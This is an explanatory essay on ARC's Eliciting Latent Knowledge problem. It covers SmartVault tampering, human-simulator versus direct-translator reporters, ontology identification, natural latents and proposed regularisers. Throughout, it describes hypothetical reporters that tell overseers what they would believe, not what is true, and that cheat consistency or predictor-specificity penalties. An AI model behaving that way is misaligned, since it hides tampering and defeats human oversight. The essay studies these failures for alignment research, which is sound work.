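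According to *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, calling the human simulator a liar is a confusion, because ELK's primary goal is for the reporter to have the structure of a direct translator, not a particular objective. In the small vault, the human simulator only applies the human's tables to a video. It can give a badly wrong answer about the exotic plan without aiming to mislead anyone.

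### Labels from an operator

The human simulator fits the training data because the labels come from people who saw only the videos and the plan. The Alignment Research Center points out in *ELK prize results* that the simulator must give the same answer in any two worlds that look the same to those people. Labels from someone who knew more than they did might therefore expose it. Christiano and colleagues try three ways of getting such labels, and each time they find a bad reporter that fits the new labels by imitating a better-informed human.

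The first proposal is to put a trusted person at the controls. The operator runs the actuators, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what happened. Operators know what they were trying to do, so they can correctly label tampering that a viewer would miss.

Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. A viewer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. If all hundred were equally likely to come to mind, a viewer who checked three would include the right one only 3% of the time. A reporter that imitated viewers would be wrong in most of these cases. A direct translator would do better, except when the operator also fooled the predictor.

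But the viewer would have understood the trick if the operator had explained it. Both people have the same Bayes net, and the viewer didn't do enough inference in it. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that does more inference, like a viewer who systematically checks all hundred vulnerabilities. The reporter can't do perfect inference, because decrypting a message from the operator, for instance, could take far too much computation. It therefore does the best inference it can.

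According to Christiano and colleagues, this is enough to match the direct translator on the training data. If the predictor correctly forecasts a clean video, it must have identified the vulnerability the operator used, and a reporter doing the best inference it can in the human's net should be able to identify it too. If the predictor misses the vulnerability, the direct translator has nothing to translate and also gets the answer wrong. The weak point is the assumption that the reporter can find whatever vulnerability the predictor finds. This requires that the necessary inference in the human's net isn't too hard, and ARC acknowledges that there are subtleties here.

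This reporter would still be much more useful than the original human simulator, because it would catch a lot of tampering that ordinary viewers miss. It fails when the tampering depends on facts that are missing from the human's net. In ARC's example, an innocuous-looking sequence of operations corrupts the computer's memory because of a property of transistors that people don't understand. An operator who used this sequence would probably have found it by chance and would be as surprised as the viewers, so predicting the operator's answers wouldn't reveal the tampering either.

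In the small vault, the missing facts change the answer a great deal. Suppose a viewer learns that the exotic plan interferes with the camera, and so raises the probability of a false feed from 0.01 to 0.95. If the viewer still gives the diamond a 0.50 chance of staying, the probability that it is there after a clean video falls from 99.0% to 0.50/0.975, or 51%. If the viewer also learns that the diamond has only a 0.05 chance of staying, that probability falls to 5.2%, which is the direct translator's answer. A reporter that imitates a human is harmless here if the human's net contains everything relevant.

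### Labels from people who know more science

ARC's next strategy is to add what the human's net lacks. People already extend their nets by reading, arguing and running experiments, all of which ARC calls "doing science". AI assistants could do much of this work and explain the results. An operator could then use the new knowledge to design tampering that nobody would have understood before. Even a reporter that did perfect inference in the original human net would get those cases wrong.

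The assistants might themselves be untrustworthy. Proposals such as debate and iterated amplification try to prevent this by training AIs only on tasks that break into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these proposals work and that the assistants honestly report what they discover.

ARC's counterexample concerns the amount of computation required. Gradient descent built the predictor's net by making whatever adjustments improved its forecasts, whether or not anyone could understand them, while science makes only changes that people can follow. There is no particular reason to expect the two processes to need the same amount of computation to acquire the same knowledge, and either could need less for a given fact. ARC gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful successor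 might well take much less computation than training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

ARC wants a solution that takes only a little more computation than training the original system, because people would have an incentive to use the unsafe version if the safe one took much more. With so little extra computation, the assistants might never discover the fact about transistors. The bad reporter would then do its best inference in the most complete net that people could understand within that limit. It would fit every label the operator could supply but miss tampering that relied on anything outside that net.

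This argument rests on plausibility and isn't backed by measurements. Christiano and colleagues accept that someone might refute it by showing that groups of humans doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. It also depends heavily on how much time and AI help people have, because the Alignment Research Center expects that with enough of either, they could eventually understand the missing facts. The argument is therefore weaker for an owner who can wait.

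### Labels from people who adopt the best net

If gradient descent learns more cheaply than science, people could try using it to improve their own net. A speculative method called *imitative generalization* works roughly like this:

1. Consider the possible changes that humans could make to their net.
2. Train a model to predict the forecasts that a human with AI assistants would make after adopting a given change.
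3. Search for the change that produces the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that humans find improbable.

People would adopt the resulting net and use it to operate the vault and label the videos. ARC again assumes that the technical difficulties can be overcome. The labels would reflect the best net the search could find within the budget, so a reporter that imitated people relying on ordinary science would get some labels wrong.

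Ideally, the search would add the behaviour of transistors and leave familiar nodes such as "diamond" and "robber" as they were. But the net that makes the best forecasts may have no "diamond" node. Someone who adopted that net could predict what the camera would show, but it is unclear how they could use it to tell whether the diamond was in the vault. The net might also keep the "diamond" node but change what it stands for, which would be even worse if nobody noticed.

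In the small vault, a single variable with eight values, numbered 1 to 8, can replace the diamond's four positions and the feed's two states. Each value keeps the probability and the video of the combination it replaces, so the new net forecasts the video as well as the old one. But a person who adopted it would have to decide which values mean "the diamond is in the vault", and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to do so. Two values produce a video with no diamond, so they must mean "gone". The other six produce a clean video, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 ways that fit what the camera shows. In the direct translator's version, four of the six mean that the diamond is in the vault. If all six do, every clean video counts as safe, which is almost exactly how the human simulator treats them.

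The Alignment Research Center suspects that better data alone can't solve ELK. It expects the training loss to also need a term that depends on the model's internal structure, not just its answers.

People who received an unfamiliar net could still study how it makes its predictions. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the code of the simulation we live in, along with enough computing power to run it and a program that turns it into video. Discovering the simulation's rules from scratch might take humanity tens of thousands of years, but with the running code, people might need only a few years to match parts of it to everyday reality. The right match might seem obvious once someone had found it. ARC finds this hope insufficient and wants a description of how people would recognise the correct match for any net they might receive.

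## What makes a translation between two models of the world correct?

Nobody has a general definition of a correct translation between two models of the world. The correct translation is obvious in the small vault because the predictor's four positions for the diamond divide into "in the vault" and "gone". It is less obvious when the predictor's variables don't correspond to the human's. Researchers call the variables a person or model uses to describe the world its *ontology*, and they call the problem of matching an AI's ontology to a human's *ontology identification*.

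### Where the question came from

De Blanc (2011) described the problem ten years before the SmartVault, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. It arises when an AI's goal refers to things in its model of the world, and the AI then replaces that model with a better one. In one example, an AI that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer basic objects and may not appear in the new model at all, so the goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*.

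A goal defined only in terms of sensor readings would survive any change of model. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, aims to maximise the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy that the AI may try to manipulate. ARC is not satisfied with cameras alone for much the same reason.

De Blanc wrote the paper at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI researchers went on to study ontology identification as the problem of restating human goals in the terms of an AI's model. John Wentworth described a closely related problem in *The Pointers Problem*. In its opening example, an AI shows a person pictures of two possible worlds and asks for a ranking. A genocide is taking place in an obscure country in one of them, but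 the person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks the worlds about equally. The person cares about a hidden variable in their own model, and the problem is to find which functions of which variables in the AI's model, if any, correspond to it.

Christiano and colleagues credit MIRI's researchers with working on the problem long before ARC did, and describe how ARC's approach differs. Earlier discussions often focused on edge cases and asked for a translation robust enough to judge actions that push the world into unfamiliar states, whereas ARC asks only for good answers in cases as clear as tampering. ARC also considers a model trained by gradient descent, while de Blanc considered an agent revising its beliefs. Finally, ARC is less confident that a trained model contains anything like a world model. Christiano and colleagues considered calling their report "narrow ontology identification"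 but chose the broader problem, ELK, and kept the older name for the special case in which the AI does inference in a probabilistic model. They were very unsure whether that case makes up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### How the variables can differ

In the textbook mismatch, the AI represents the world with lower-level variables than ours, such as atoms instead of solid objects and fluids. Christiano and colleagues find this picture useful for building examples but don't think it is very likely. They also expect it to be one of the easier cases, because scientists are good at working out how small parts make up familiar things.

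The AI's variables could instead be higher-level than the human's. ARC imagines an AI that makes long-term forecasts from alien principles of sociology, without representing what any individual person wants or believes. The direct translator assumes that each of the human's nodes is a function of the predictor's nodes. That assumption is doubtful if the predictor represents only large-scale trends, because the same trend is compatible with many different sets of individual beliefs. Working out individual beliefs from the trends would take more inference, and might give only probabilities.

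ARC is by far the most worried about a messy mismatch, in which the AI's variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not be anything a person would recognise as an abstraction. Rules for how to think might be tangled up with beliefs about the world, or the AI might reason directly about a mass of correlations with no hierarchy. ARC's evidence is modest. People who looked inside the large language models of 2021 recognised some of the structure but not a lot of the rest. ARC considers it plausible that such models mostly use human concepts, but says nobody knew enough to be confident.

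If prediction takes much less computation with the alien concepts than with human ones, training the predictor to use human concepts from the start would exceed ARC's limit on extra computation, even though that approach might seem simpler.

### A world simple enough to write down

ARC made one case fully precise to show that the argument doesn't depend on informal descriptions of diamonds. The world in this case is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

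The predictor knows these rules. Its latent state is a probability for each possible history of the whole grid. Humans never see individual cells. They see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and from the way these counts change they have come to believe in several kinds of object:

| Human's name | Live cells | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Stays still |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth |
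| D | 5 | Moves diagonally |
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still |

The human's rules are probabilistic. For example, an Active region becomes Stable on 10% of steps and emits a D on 2%. The underlying game has no randomness. A D has the size and movement of a glider, a group of five cells that takes four steps to move one cell diagonally.

Both reporters answer questions of the form "What is the probability that this object is at this place at this time?" In outline:

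```
def infer(prior, counts_of, seen):
    # keep the histories that fit the counts, then rescale to total 1
    fits = {h: p for h, p in prior.items()
            if counts_of(h)[:len(seen)] == seen}
    total = sum(fits.values())
    return {h: p / total for h, p in fits.items()}

latent = infer(predictor_prior, counts_from_cells, counts_so_far)

def direct_translator(latent, q):
    pattern = cell_pattern(q.object)
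    return sum(p for cells, p in latent.items()
               if cells.contain(pattern, q.place, q.time))

def human_simulator(latent, q):
    answer = 0
    for cells, p in latent.items():
        seen = counts_from_cells(cells)
        belief = infer(human_prior, counts_from_objects, seen)
        answer += p * sum(b for objects, b in belief.items()
                          if objects.contain(q.object, q.place, q.time))
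    return answer
```

The direct translator looks up the cell pattern for a D and adds up the probabilities of all histories with that pattern in the right place. The human simulator reduces each history to its counts, works out what a human would believe after seeing them, and averages the results. ARC's printed code starts the human's inference from the predictor's prior. This must be a slip, because the inference would then return histories of cells, which contain no object called D. The version above therefore starts from the human's prior.

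*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier write-up of a week's work with Christiano that ARC's report replaced, describes what tampering could look like in this world. People build thick walls of unchanging cells to protect the path of a glider. An adversary turns part of a wall into churning cells that keep their total constant, and then slips through. Suppose the predictor gives this a probability of 90%. Asked whether the wall is still Stable, the direct translator says 10%. The human simulator gives whatever probability a human would give after seeing constant counts, which is probably close to 100%. (Since no single pattern covers everything Stable, the translator needs a test here, such as whether every cell stays the same on the next step.)

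Even in this world, the correct translation of A is unclear. ARC assigns each familiar object a precise pattern of cells, but the human describes an A as four live cells that stay still, which fits both the *block*, a two-by-two square, and the *tub*, four cells around an empty one. If the translator takes A to mean a block, it will say that a tub is not an A. Neither the counts nor the human's table settles whether a tub is an A or merely Stable.

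### Same observations, different hidden nodes

Christiano and colleagues admit they can't specify precisely what the translating functions should do, or even say why anyone should expect them to exist. Their intuition is that a correct translation would go from the predictor's net to the reality both nets reflect, and then to the human's net.

The difficulty is that good predictions don't determine how a net's hidden nodes correspond to reality. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the general point in 1975 that two theories can agree on every possible observation and still have completely different internal structures. Two sensors are enough to show it. Suppose a camera and a pressure plate each report whether the diamond is there, and over a long period both say yes 41% of the time, both say no 41% of the time, only the camera says yes 9% of the time, and only the plate says yes 9% of the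 time. Each of these nets has one hidden node, "the diamond is there", which is true half the time:

| Assumption about the sensors | Chance of a diamond if only the camera says yes |
|---|---|
| Each is wrong 10% of the time, independently | 50% |
| The camera is always right, and the plate is wrong 18% of the time | 100% |
| The plate is always right, and the camera is wrong 18% of the time | 0% |

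All three nets predict exactly the same readings, so no amount of data from these two sensors could distinguish them. A third sensor with independent errors would help if the hidden node could have only two values. But a node with four values that recorded the first two readings would still fit perfectly.

Statisticians have long argued about whether latent variables refer to real things. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 complaint that researchers name a latent variable and then treat it as something real beyond their measurements. Everitt held that a latent variable contains nothing beyond the observed variables and the model's assumptions. If that were true of "the diamond is there", a fake that produced all the right readings would count as a diamond, and the human simulator would be making no mistake.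 ELK only makes sense if the human's word "diamond" refers to an object in the vault, not a pattern in the readings.

ARC's practical response is that one test case is enough to show that a training method fails, provided everyone can see what the right translation is. The glider is such a case. This is a reasonable way to find failures, but if a method passed every obvious case, we would still need some account of why its translation was right in the others.

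### Matching how the models behave

As a general answer, De Blanc proposed choosing the translation that lets each model imitate the other as closely as possible. Computer scientists call two systems *bisimilar* if they can imitate each other step by step.

The proposal covers models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model has subscript 0 and the new one subscript 1. The translation φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a second translation, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse, goes the other way. The best pair minimises

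Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences for each starting state. The first term translates a new state into the old model, takes a step there, translates back, and checks the result against a step in the new model. The second checks that the translated state gives the same sensor readings, and the other two terms do the same in the opposite direction. (De Blanc's printed formula applies an extra translation to the sensor tables. The sizes of the tables don't allow this, and the text describes the version given here.)

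De Blanc tested the idea on an AI that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found a translation that matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and splits the middle square almost evenly between the old corridor's two inner squares. The translation keeps the AI's goal at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

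The imitation is only approximate. If the AI is on the second of the five squares and steps right, it arrives at the third, but the route through the old model gives the third square a probability of 28% and the fourth 72%.

De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. Christiano and colleagues object that it favors the wrong translation when someone has tampered with the sensors. If the tampering makes a world in state X look to humans exactly like state Y, the method scores best when it translates X as Y rather than as "a world whose sensors look like Y", because Y behaves exactly as X appears to behave.

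In an invented example, the only action is to wait, and nothing ever changes state. In the human's model, the state is either "diamond safe", where the video is always clean, or "fake", where 10% of readings show a glitch. The predictor's model has three states: the real diamond, a crude fake that glitches 10% of the time, and a perfect fake that never does. The real diamond naturally matches "diamond safe", and the crude fake matches "fake". Translating the perfect fake as "diamond safe" gives a total of 1.39, using natural logarithms, while translating it correctly as "fake" gives 1.51.

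Most of that total is unavoidable, because three states have to fit into two and the translation back can't separate the pair that share a state. The difference of 0.12 comes from the glitches, which the human's model wrongly predicts for a perfect fake. So the method favors the wrong translation because the fake has no glitches.

Matching only the changes from one state to the next, without the sensor readings, would be worse. The earlier Game of Life write-up points out that a translation could then send every state of the world to an empty grid. An empty grid stays empty, so the translation would always be consistent even though it would give no information about the world.

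### Natural latents

Another approach is to ask which hidden variables are safe to translate. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about two people, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. A latent may satisfy two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once you know the latent, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
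- *Redundancy*: you can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies both is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas is an example. You can measure it from any sizeable region of the gas, and once you know it, the detailed state of one region gives you almost no information about a distant one.

Suppose Alice's latent and Bob's both satisfy mediation. Then Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is also redundant. If hers is redundant, it can be worked out from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, so it is part of what X₁ and X₂ have in common. Everything they have in common must pass through Bob's latent, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. To be certain, Alice therefore needs her latent to be a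 function of each one separately, which means it must be redundant.

Bob's two trivial choices are the net in which the camera is always right and the net in which the plate is. The first net's hidden node isn't a function of either sensor's reading, because a single reading that is wrong 10% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of the initial 1 bit of uncertainty about the diamond. If each sensor were wrong only 0.1% of the time, a reading would leave 0.011 bits. The theorem also covers approximate cases like this one, and guarantees that any other latent satisfying mediation would leave at most twice as much uncertainty, 0.023 bits. More reliable sensors therefore bring all the possible nets closer to agreement.

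Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if you can calculate some quantity from either observable alone, and the two observables are independent once you know that quantity. Wentworth and Lorell still expect many different minds to use natural latents where they exist, and argue that minds converge on shared concepts in practice. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have already narrowed down its possible meanings, and neural networks appear to contain representations of many human concepts.

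*Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's earlier work, separates the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that his mathematics correctly describes those abstractions. *Abstractions are not Natural* criticizes the first claim. If that claim is right, the messy mismatch that ARC fears should be uncommon, but a method that must work in the worst case can't rely on this.

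### Is "the diamond is in the vault" a natural latent?

The theorem would help most if it applied to D, the human's node for whether the diamond is in the vault. D only needs to satisfy redundancy if the predictor's hidden nodes satisfy mediation, because Wentworth and Lorell also prove that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy.

Whether D is redundant depends on the plan. Suppose one of the two observables is the second video. For a plain plan in the small vault, the video reduces the uncertainty about D from 1 bit to 0.04 bits, so D is nearly redundant. For the exotic plan, the video barely reduces the predictor's uncertainty, from 0.286 bits to 0.283 bits. Alice and Bob also no longer agree, since the human and the predictor give a clean video very different probabilities. The theorem therefore applies approximately to the cases people could already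 label, but not to the exotic plan.

Fixing the translation on plain plans does not ensure that it will be correct on exotic ones. An approximate guarantee on plain plans allows a little error, and a hidden theft has a probability of only 0.5% on those plans, so a translation that got every hidden theft wrong would still fit almost perfectly. On plain plans, "the diamond is in the vault" and "the video shows a diamond" are nearly the same variable.

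Finer details can sometimes distinguish the real diamond from a fake. If the real diamond has a tiny scratch, every frame that shows the diamond carries information about the scratch. After a swap for a fake without the scratch, later frames no longer depend on earlier ones in the usual way, and someone studying the predictor's probabilities could detect the change. This method fails if the thief copies the diamond perfectly. The predictor might not calculate where the real diamond went if its location didn't affect the video. Someone would then have to extract the predictor's rules for how objects move and run them further than the predictor did.

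There is also no easy mathematical way to pick out the diamond. The information that many frames share includes the walls and the lighting, and a single summary of all of it doesn't mark the diamond as a separate part.

### Chairs, strawberries and miasma

ARC sets aside questions that have no clear answer, but uses a few of them to explain what it wants from a translation. As in the case of the machine that makes Bob say "Paris", the translation must not present the human's simple explanation of why a scene looks normal as true when something else is responsible.

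Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and a person asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. The AI's model contains no lasting object called a chair, but it should still answer yes, because "it is the same chair" is the human's explanation of why the chair looks the same. If someone had secretly swapped the chair for an identical one, it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing happened to it. That explanation would be just as wrong if someone had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time within that minute, even though people could argue about whether the result is still the same chair.

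A strawberry that an AI builds from scratch is a harder case, since it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry. ARC would ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. An artificial strawberry has no such history, and the best explanation in human terms might be that its atoms came together by chance or that something happened beyond human understanding. A person can therefore reject it without deciding whether it is really a strawberry.

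This approach compares explanations instead of objects, which avoids some arguments about definitions. It is also stricter than the node-by-node picture, because a translation must preserve the reasons for a node's value as well as the value itself.

In the last case, the human's explanation is false. People believe that bad air, or *miasma*, causes the flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party and miasma is people's only explanation for such clusters, ARC's intuition is that the AI should say miasma was present, since something real produces the pattern that people use the word for. If someone poisoned the guests one by one instead, the AI should say there was no miasma, although the pattern of illness looks the same. But the human idea of miasma is not detailed enough to settle many other cases, such as a virus that spreads by touch. ARC would not accept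 an example about miasma as proof that a training method had failed, and considers the right answer there more a question for philosophy than for machine learning.

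## What does the picture imply about preferring simple, fast or consistent reporters?

The direct translator and the human simulator can give the same answers to every question that people are able to label, but they compute those answers differently. ARC therefore looks for a *regulariser*, an extra term in the training loss that penalises some property of the reporter, such as its size or its running time. Training then minimises

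loss = question loss + λ × penalty

where the number λ sets the strength of the penalty (Christiano and colleagues use 0.1 in their pseudocode). If both reporters answer every training question perfectly, any positive λ favours the one with the smaller penalty.

For each regulariser they consider, Christiano and colleagues describe a counterexample, a pair of Bayes nets for which the human simulator has the smaller penalty. Each counterexample needs some special feature, such as a huge difference in size between the two nets, and it applies to a trained neural network only if the network has a similar feature.

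### Simplicity

The human simulator has to contain the human's whole model, including the relationships between concepts, to repeat the human's inference. The direct translator needs only a definition of each concept in terms of the predictor's nodes, which sounds shorter. Engineers already have rough ways to favour simple models. *Weight decay* penalises large adjustable values, and *early stopping* ends training before the model has fitted every detail of the data. People could also train a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are. The translator would then need only one definition, but the simulator would still need the human's whole model.

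ARC's counterexample enlarges the predictor's net but not the human's, so the simulator stays the same size while the translator may have to grow. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. The definition of a person might be manageable if the predictor describes the world as rigid bodies, but each further layer of description, such as molecules, atoms or fields, could lengthen it until it is longer than the human's entire model. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example isn't very realistic, and that the layers can't continue forever because the physical world has only finite complexity. They expect other kinds of mismatch between the nets to have a similar effect.

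The growth is easier to see in the Game of Life world. The translator has to store a pattern of cells for each familiar object. A glider fits in a three-by-three square, so nine bits are enough. If the human's objects were much larger, the length of the stored patterns would grow in proportion to the number of cells. The human's rules would grow far more slowly, because a rule like "moves diagonally" is the same length whatever the object's size. If the human's model took 50,000 bits, a single patternless object 224 cells wide and 224 cells high would make the translator longer than the model.

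This assumes that large objects have no short description. A repetitive pattern might have one, and the translator might not need to store the pattern. Christiano and colleagues suggest giving the reporter a few facts about diamonds (they are rare, hard and sparkly, and occur in the earth's mantle) and searching for a definition that fits everything else people believe about them. In the Game of Life, a few facts about how an object moves might be enough to identify the glider. But the human simulator also fits what people believe about diamonds, so the search must be restricted to a family of definitions that excludes it, and nobody knows whether such a family exists.

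The counterexample therefore works only if the predictor's net is far larger than the human's and the translation between them gets longer as the predictor's net grows. A large neural network doesn't necessarily require a long translation. If a single value inside the network tracked whether the diamond was there, a simple reporter could read that value, although someone would still have to check that it didn't track what people *think* about the diamond.

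### Speed

The human simulator has to do inference in the human's net to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up something the predictor has already computed. This suggests penalising reporters for the time they take.

Looking things up in the predictor's net may be slow if the net is big enough. With 10¹³ nodes, an answer that depends on many of them could take a lot of computation even if the reporter does very little with each. In the Game of Life, finding a large object means checking every cell in its pattern. The human's inference uses only coarse counts, and ARC assumes that these get coarser as objects get larger, so the inference's running time grows more slowly with object size.

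That would settle the matter if the human simulator always took the same time, but the simulator ARC worries about does the best inference it can, and inference can be extremely hard. The predictor has already solved difficult inference problems in its own net, and the translator can reuse the results. The translator's advantage might grow as the predictor grows.

The counterexample therefore also works only if inference in the human's net is easy on the training questions. A question about the contents of an encrypted message would be too hard for the simulator, but probably also for the translator, because the predictor is unlikely to have decrypted the message. To favour the translator, the training data needs questions whose answers the labellers know and the predictor has worked out, but which the simulator can answer only with a lot of computation.

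Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones and can't rule out a clever dataset that would get around it. They would be happy even if the fastest reporter were dishonest, as long as part of it used direct translation, because people might be able to extract that part. Whether the counterexample carries over to a neural network depends as much on the labelled questions as on the network.

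### Reading only the early parts of the computation

The predictor computes its prediction of the second video last. The human simulator needs that prediction, while the direct translator needs only the nodes for the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier. ARC's next regulariser lets a reporter select which of the predictor's values to read, and penalises it for all the computation used to produce them. It also penalises the reporter's own computation. Otherwise a reporter could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work without penalty.

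In the variational autoencoder, each entry of the latent *z* is computed from a random number and the entries before it. ARC would give the reporter the random numbers instead of *z*, along with the first video and the plan, and penalise its running time. Using a late entry of *z* would then take longer, because the reporter would have to compute the earlier entries first.

Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips much later. If the predictor works through events in order, it might reach the theft at step 100 and the rip at step 500. The translator can answer that the diamond is not in the room at step 100, but the simulator has to wait until step 500, because what viewers will believe depends on whether the screen rips.

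For the counterexample, ARC imagines a more careful robber, who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals it only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that viewers will believe the diamond is safe. A bad reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will stay or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training data without causing errors there, training may favour it, and the reporter will then miss this kind of robbery.

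This requires cases in which people's mistaken belief can be predicted before the truth can. Further prediction must also take so much computation that looking for shortcuts is worthwhile. Christiano and colleagues compare the regulariser to attaching a reporter at every layer of a neural network and preferring the earlier ones. The worry is then that an early layer might contain enough information to predict what viewers will think, but not enough to determine what happened.

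### Reporters that fit only one predictor

A direct translator is specific to the way one predictor represents the world. For example, it might decide whether there is a diamond in the room by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, which would produce nonsense with a predictor that used those nodes for something else. The human simulator reads only the nodes for the videos and the plan, so it gives plausible answers with any predictor that represents them in the same way. ARC therefore considers a penalty that grows with the number of predictors a reporter can give plausible answers with.

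This is less arbitrary than it sounds. If you already know the human's model, a dictionary between the two models tells you a lot about the predictor's. The translator's description can therefore do part of the job of describing the predictor. Some invented numbers show the effect:

| | With the translator | With the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the reporter | 300 | 100 |
| What remains to describe of the predictor | 750 | 1,000 |
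| Total | 1,050 | 1,100 |

The translator is longer than the simulator, but the total is shorter.

Nobody can count all possible predictors, so ARC's algorithm starts from the real predictor and uses gradient descent to look for a simpler one that still fits the reporter. The more complexity this search can remove, the larger the reporter's penalty.

A bad reporter can avoid the penalty by memorising what the predictor should look like. Before each answer, it checks a random part of the predictor against this description. If the part matches, it answers as a human simulator, and otherwise it gives nonsense answers. This reporter works with only one predictor and takes little extra time, but it must store the description. In the table's example, this would add 1,000 units to the simulator's 100. If the predictor took only 50 units to describe, the bad reporter would need about 150, while the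 translator would still need 300.

The counterexample therefore needs a predictor's net that is huge but has a short description. A net for low-level physics could be like this, because vast numbers of atoms obey the same few laws. But a good predictor also has to know which starting arrangements of atoms are likely, and some of those arrangements are people. Describing them includes everything the predictor knows about human psychology, which makes the description long. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make the regulariser work, because both reporters contain a model of how humans answer questions and so help equally to describe that part of the predictor. They consider the question open.

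*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also sees significant promise in this regulariser when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which it considers the typical case. The counterexample would not fit well with a neural network that stores millions of separate facts.

### Consistency across different inputs

The human simulator answers questions about each input separately, so people could look for suspicious patterns across many inputs. For example, two plans might be almost identical, except that the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions only the obvious tampering may be repeating what a viewer would say.

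Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory. A weak checker can verify many more claims by questioning two powerful machines that can't communicate than by questioning one, because the machines' answers must be consistent even though neither knows what the other is asked. A reporter that doesn't know which other inputs people will look at is in a similar position.

In ARC's worked example, a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops the theft. Across a range of plans, there is a 1% chance that the vault succeeds and a 1% chance that it tampers with the sensors so that the diamond looks safe. Some plans have an innocent-looking property X, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location, which can corrupt nearby memory. The predictor accounts for this and puts the chance of tampering given X at 49%. The human can notice X but doesn't know it matters,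 so the human's estimate stays at 1%.

The direct translator reports the predictor's probabilities, which are 49% for tampering, 1% for the diamond being safe, and 0.49% for both, since the example treats the two events as independent. The chance that the diamond *looks* safe is therefore 49 + 1 − 0.49, or about 49.5%.

The human simulator's figures take two steps. In the human's net, the chance that the diamond looks safe is 1 + 1 − 0.01 = 1.99%. If it does look safe, the human puts the chance of tampering at 1/1.99, or 50.3%, and the chance that the diamond is really safe at the same figure. The chance of both is 0.01/1.99, or 0.50%. But the videos come from the predictor, which makes the diamond look safe 49.5% of the time, so the simulator's overall figures are 49.5% of these:

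| Given X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 24.9% |
| Diamond safe | 1% | 24.9% |
| Both | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.49% | 6.2% |

ARC's report gives 0.5% as the chance that the simulator reports both events, but that is the chance given a clean video, and it still has to be multiplied by how often clean videos occur. The corrected figure strengthens the pattern, because the simulator then reports both events together about 25 times less often than it would if they were independent.

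The pattern arises because clean videos are far more common than the human's net predicts, and the simulator attributes each one to either tampering or a successful defence, but hardly ever to both. The correlation would disappear if clean videos occurred exactly 1.99% of the time, as the human's net predicts, and would be positive if they were rarer. In reality, tampering and a successful defence might not be independent, since the vault may have the resources for only one of them. But whenever people underestimate the chance of a clean video, the simulator's correlation will be more negative than the translator's. People could therefore work out in which direction the simulator's correlation should be skewed and penalise reporters whose answers are skewed that way.

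A reporter can pass this check without telling the truth. It could swap the translator's two figures and give a 1% chance of tampering and a 49% chance that the diamond is safe. The events would still be independent, and clean videos would be just as common. The human, who can tell only that X helps *somehow*, would have no reason to object. Christiano and colleagues suspect that every set of consistency checks allows some false story, because people normally also need a preference for simple theories to choose between consistent stories.

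In ARC's version of cheating, the reporter starts from the human simulator's answers, looks for suspicious correlations, and adjusts the answers to cancel them without changing what they imply about the video. It can also push the correlations past zero and look *more* consistent than the direct translator. Nearly all of this work is done in the human's model, so it takes very little compute compared with a huge predictor. The exception is working out whether people over- or underestimate the chance of a clean video given X, which seems to require running the predictor on many inputs.

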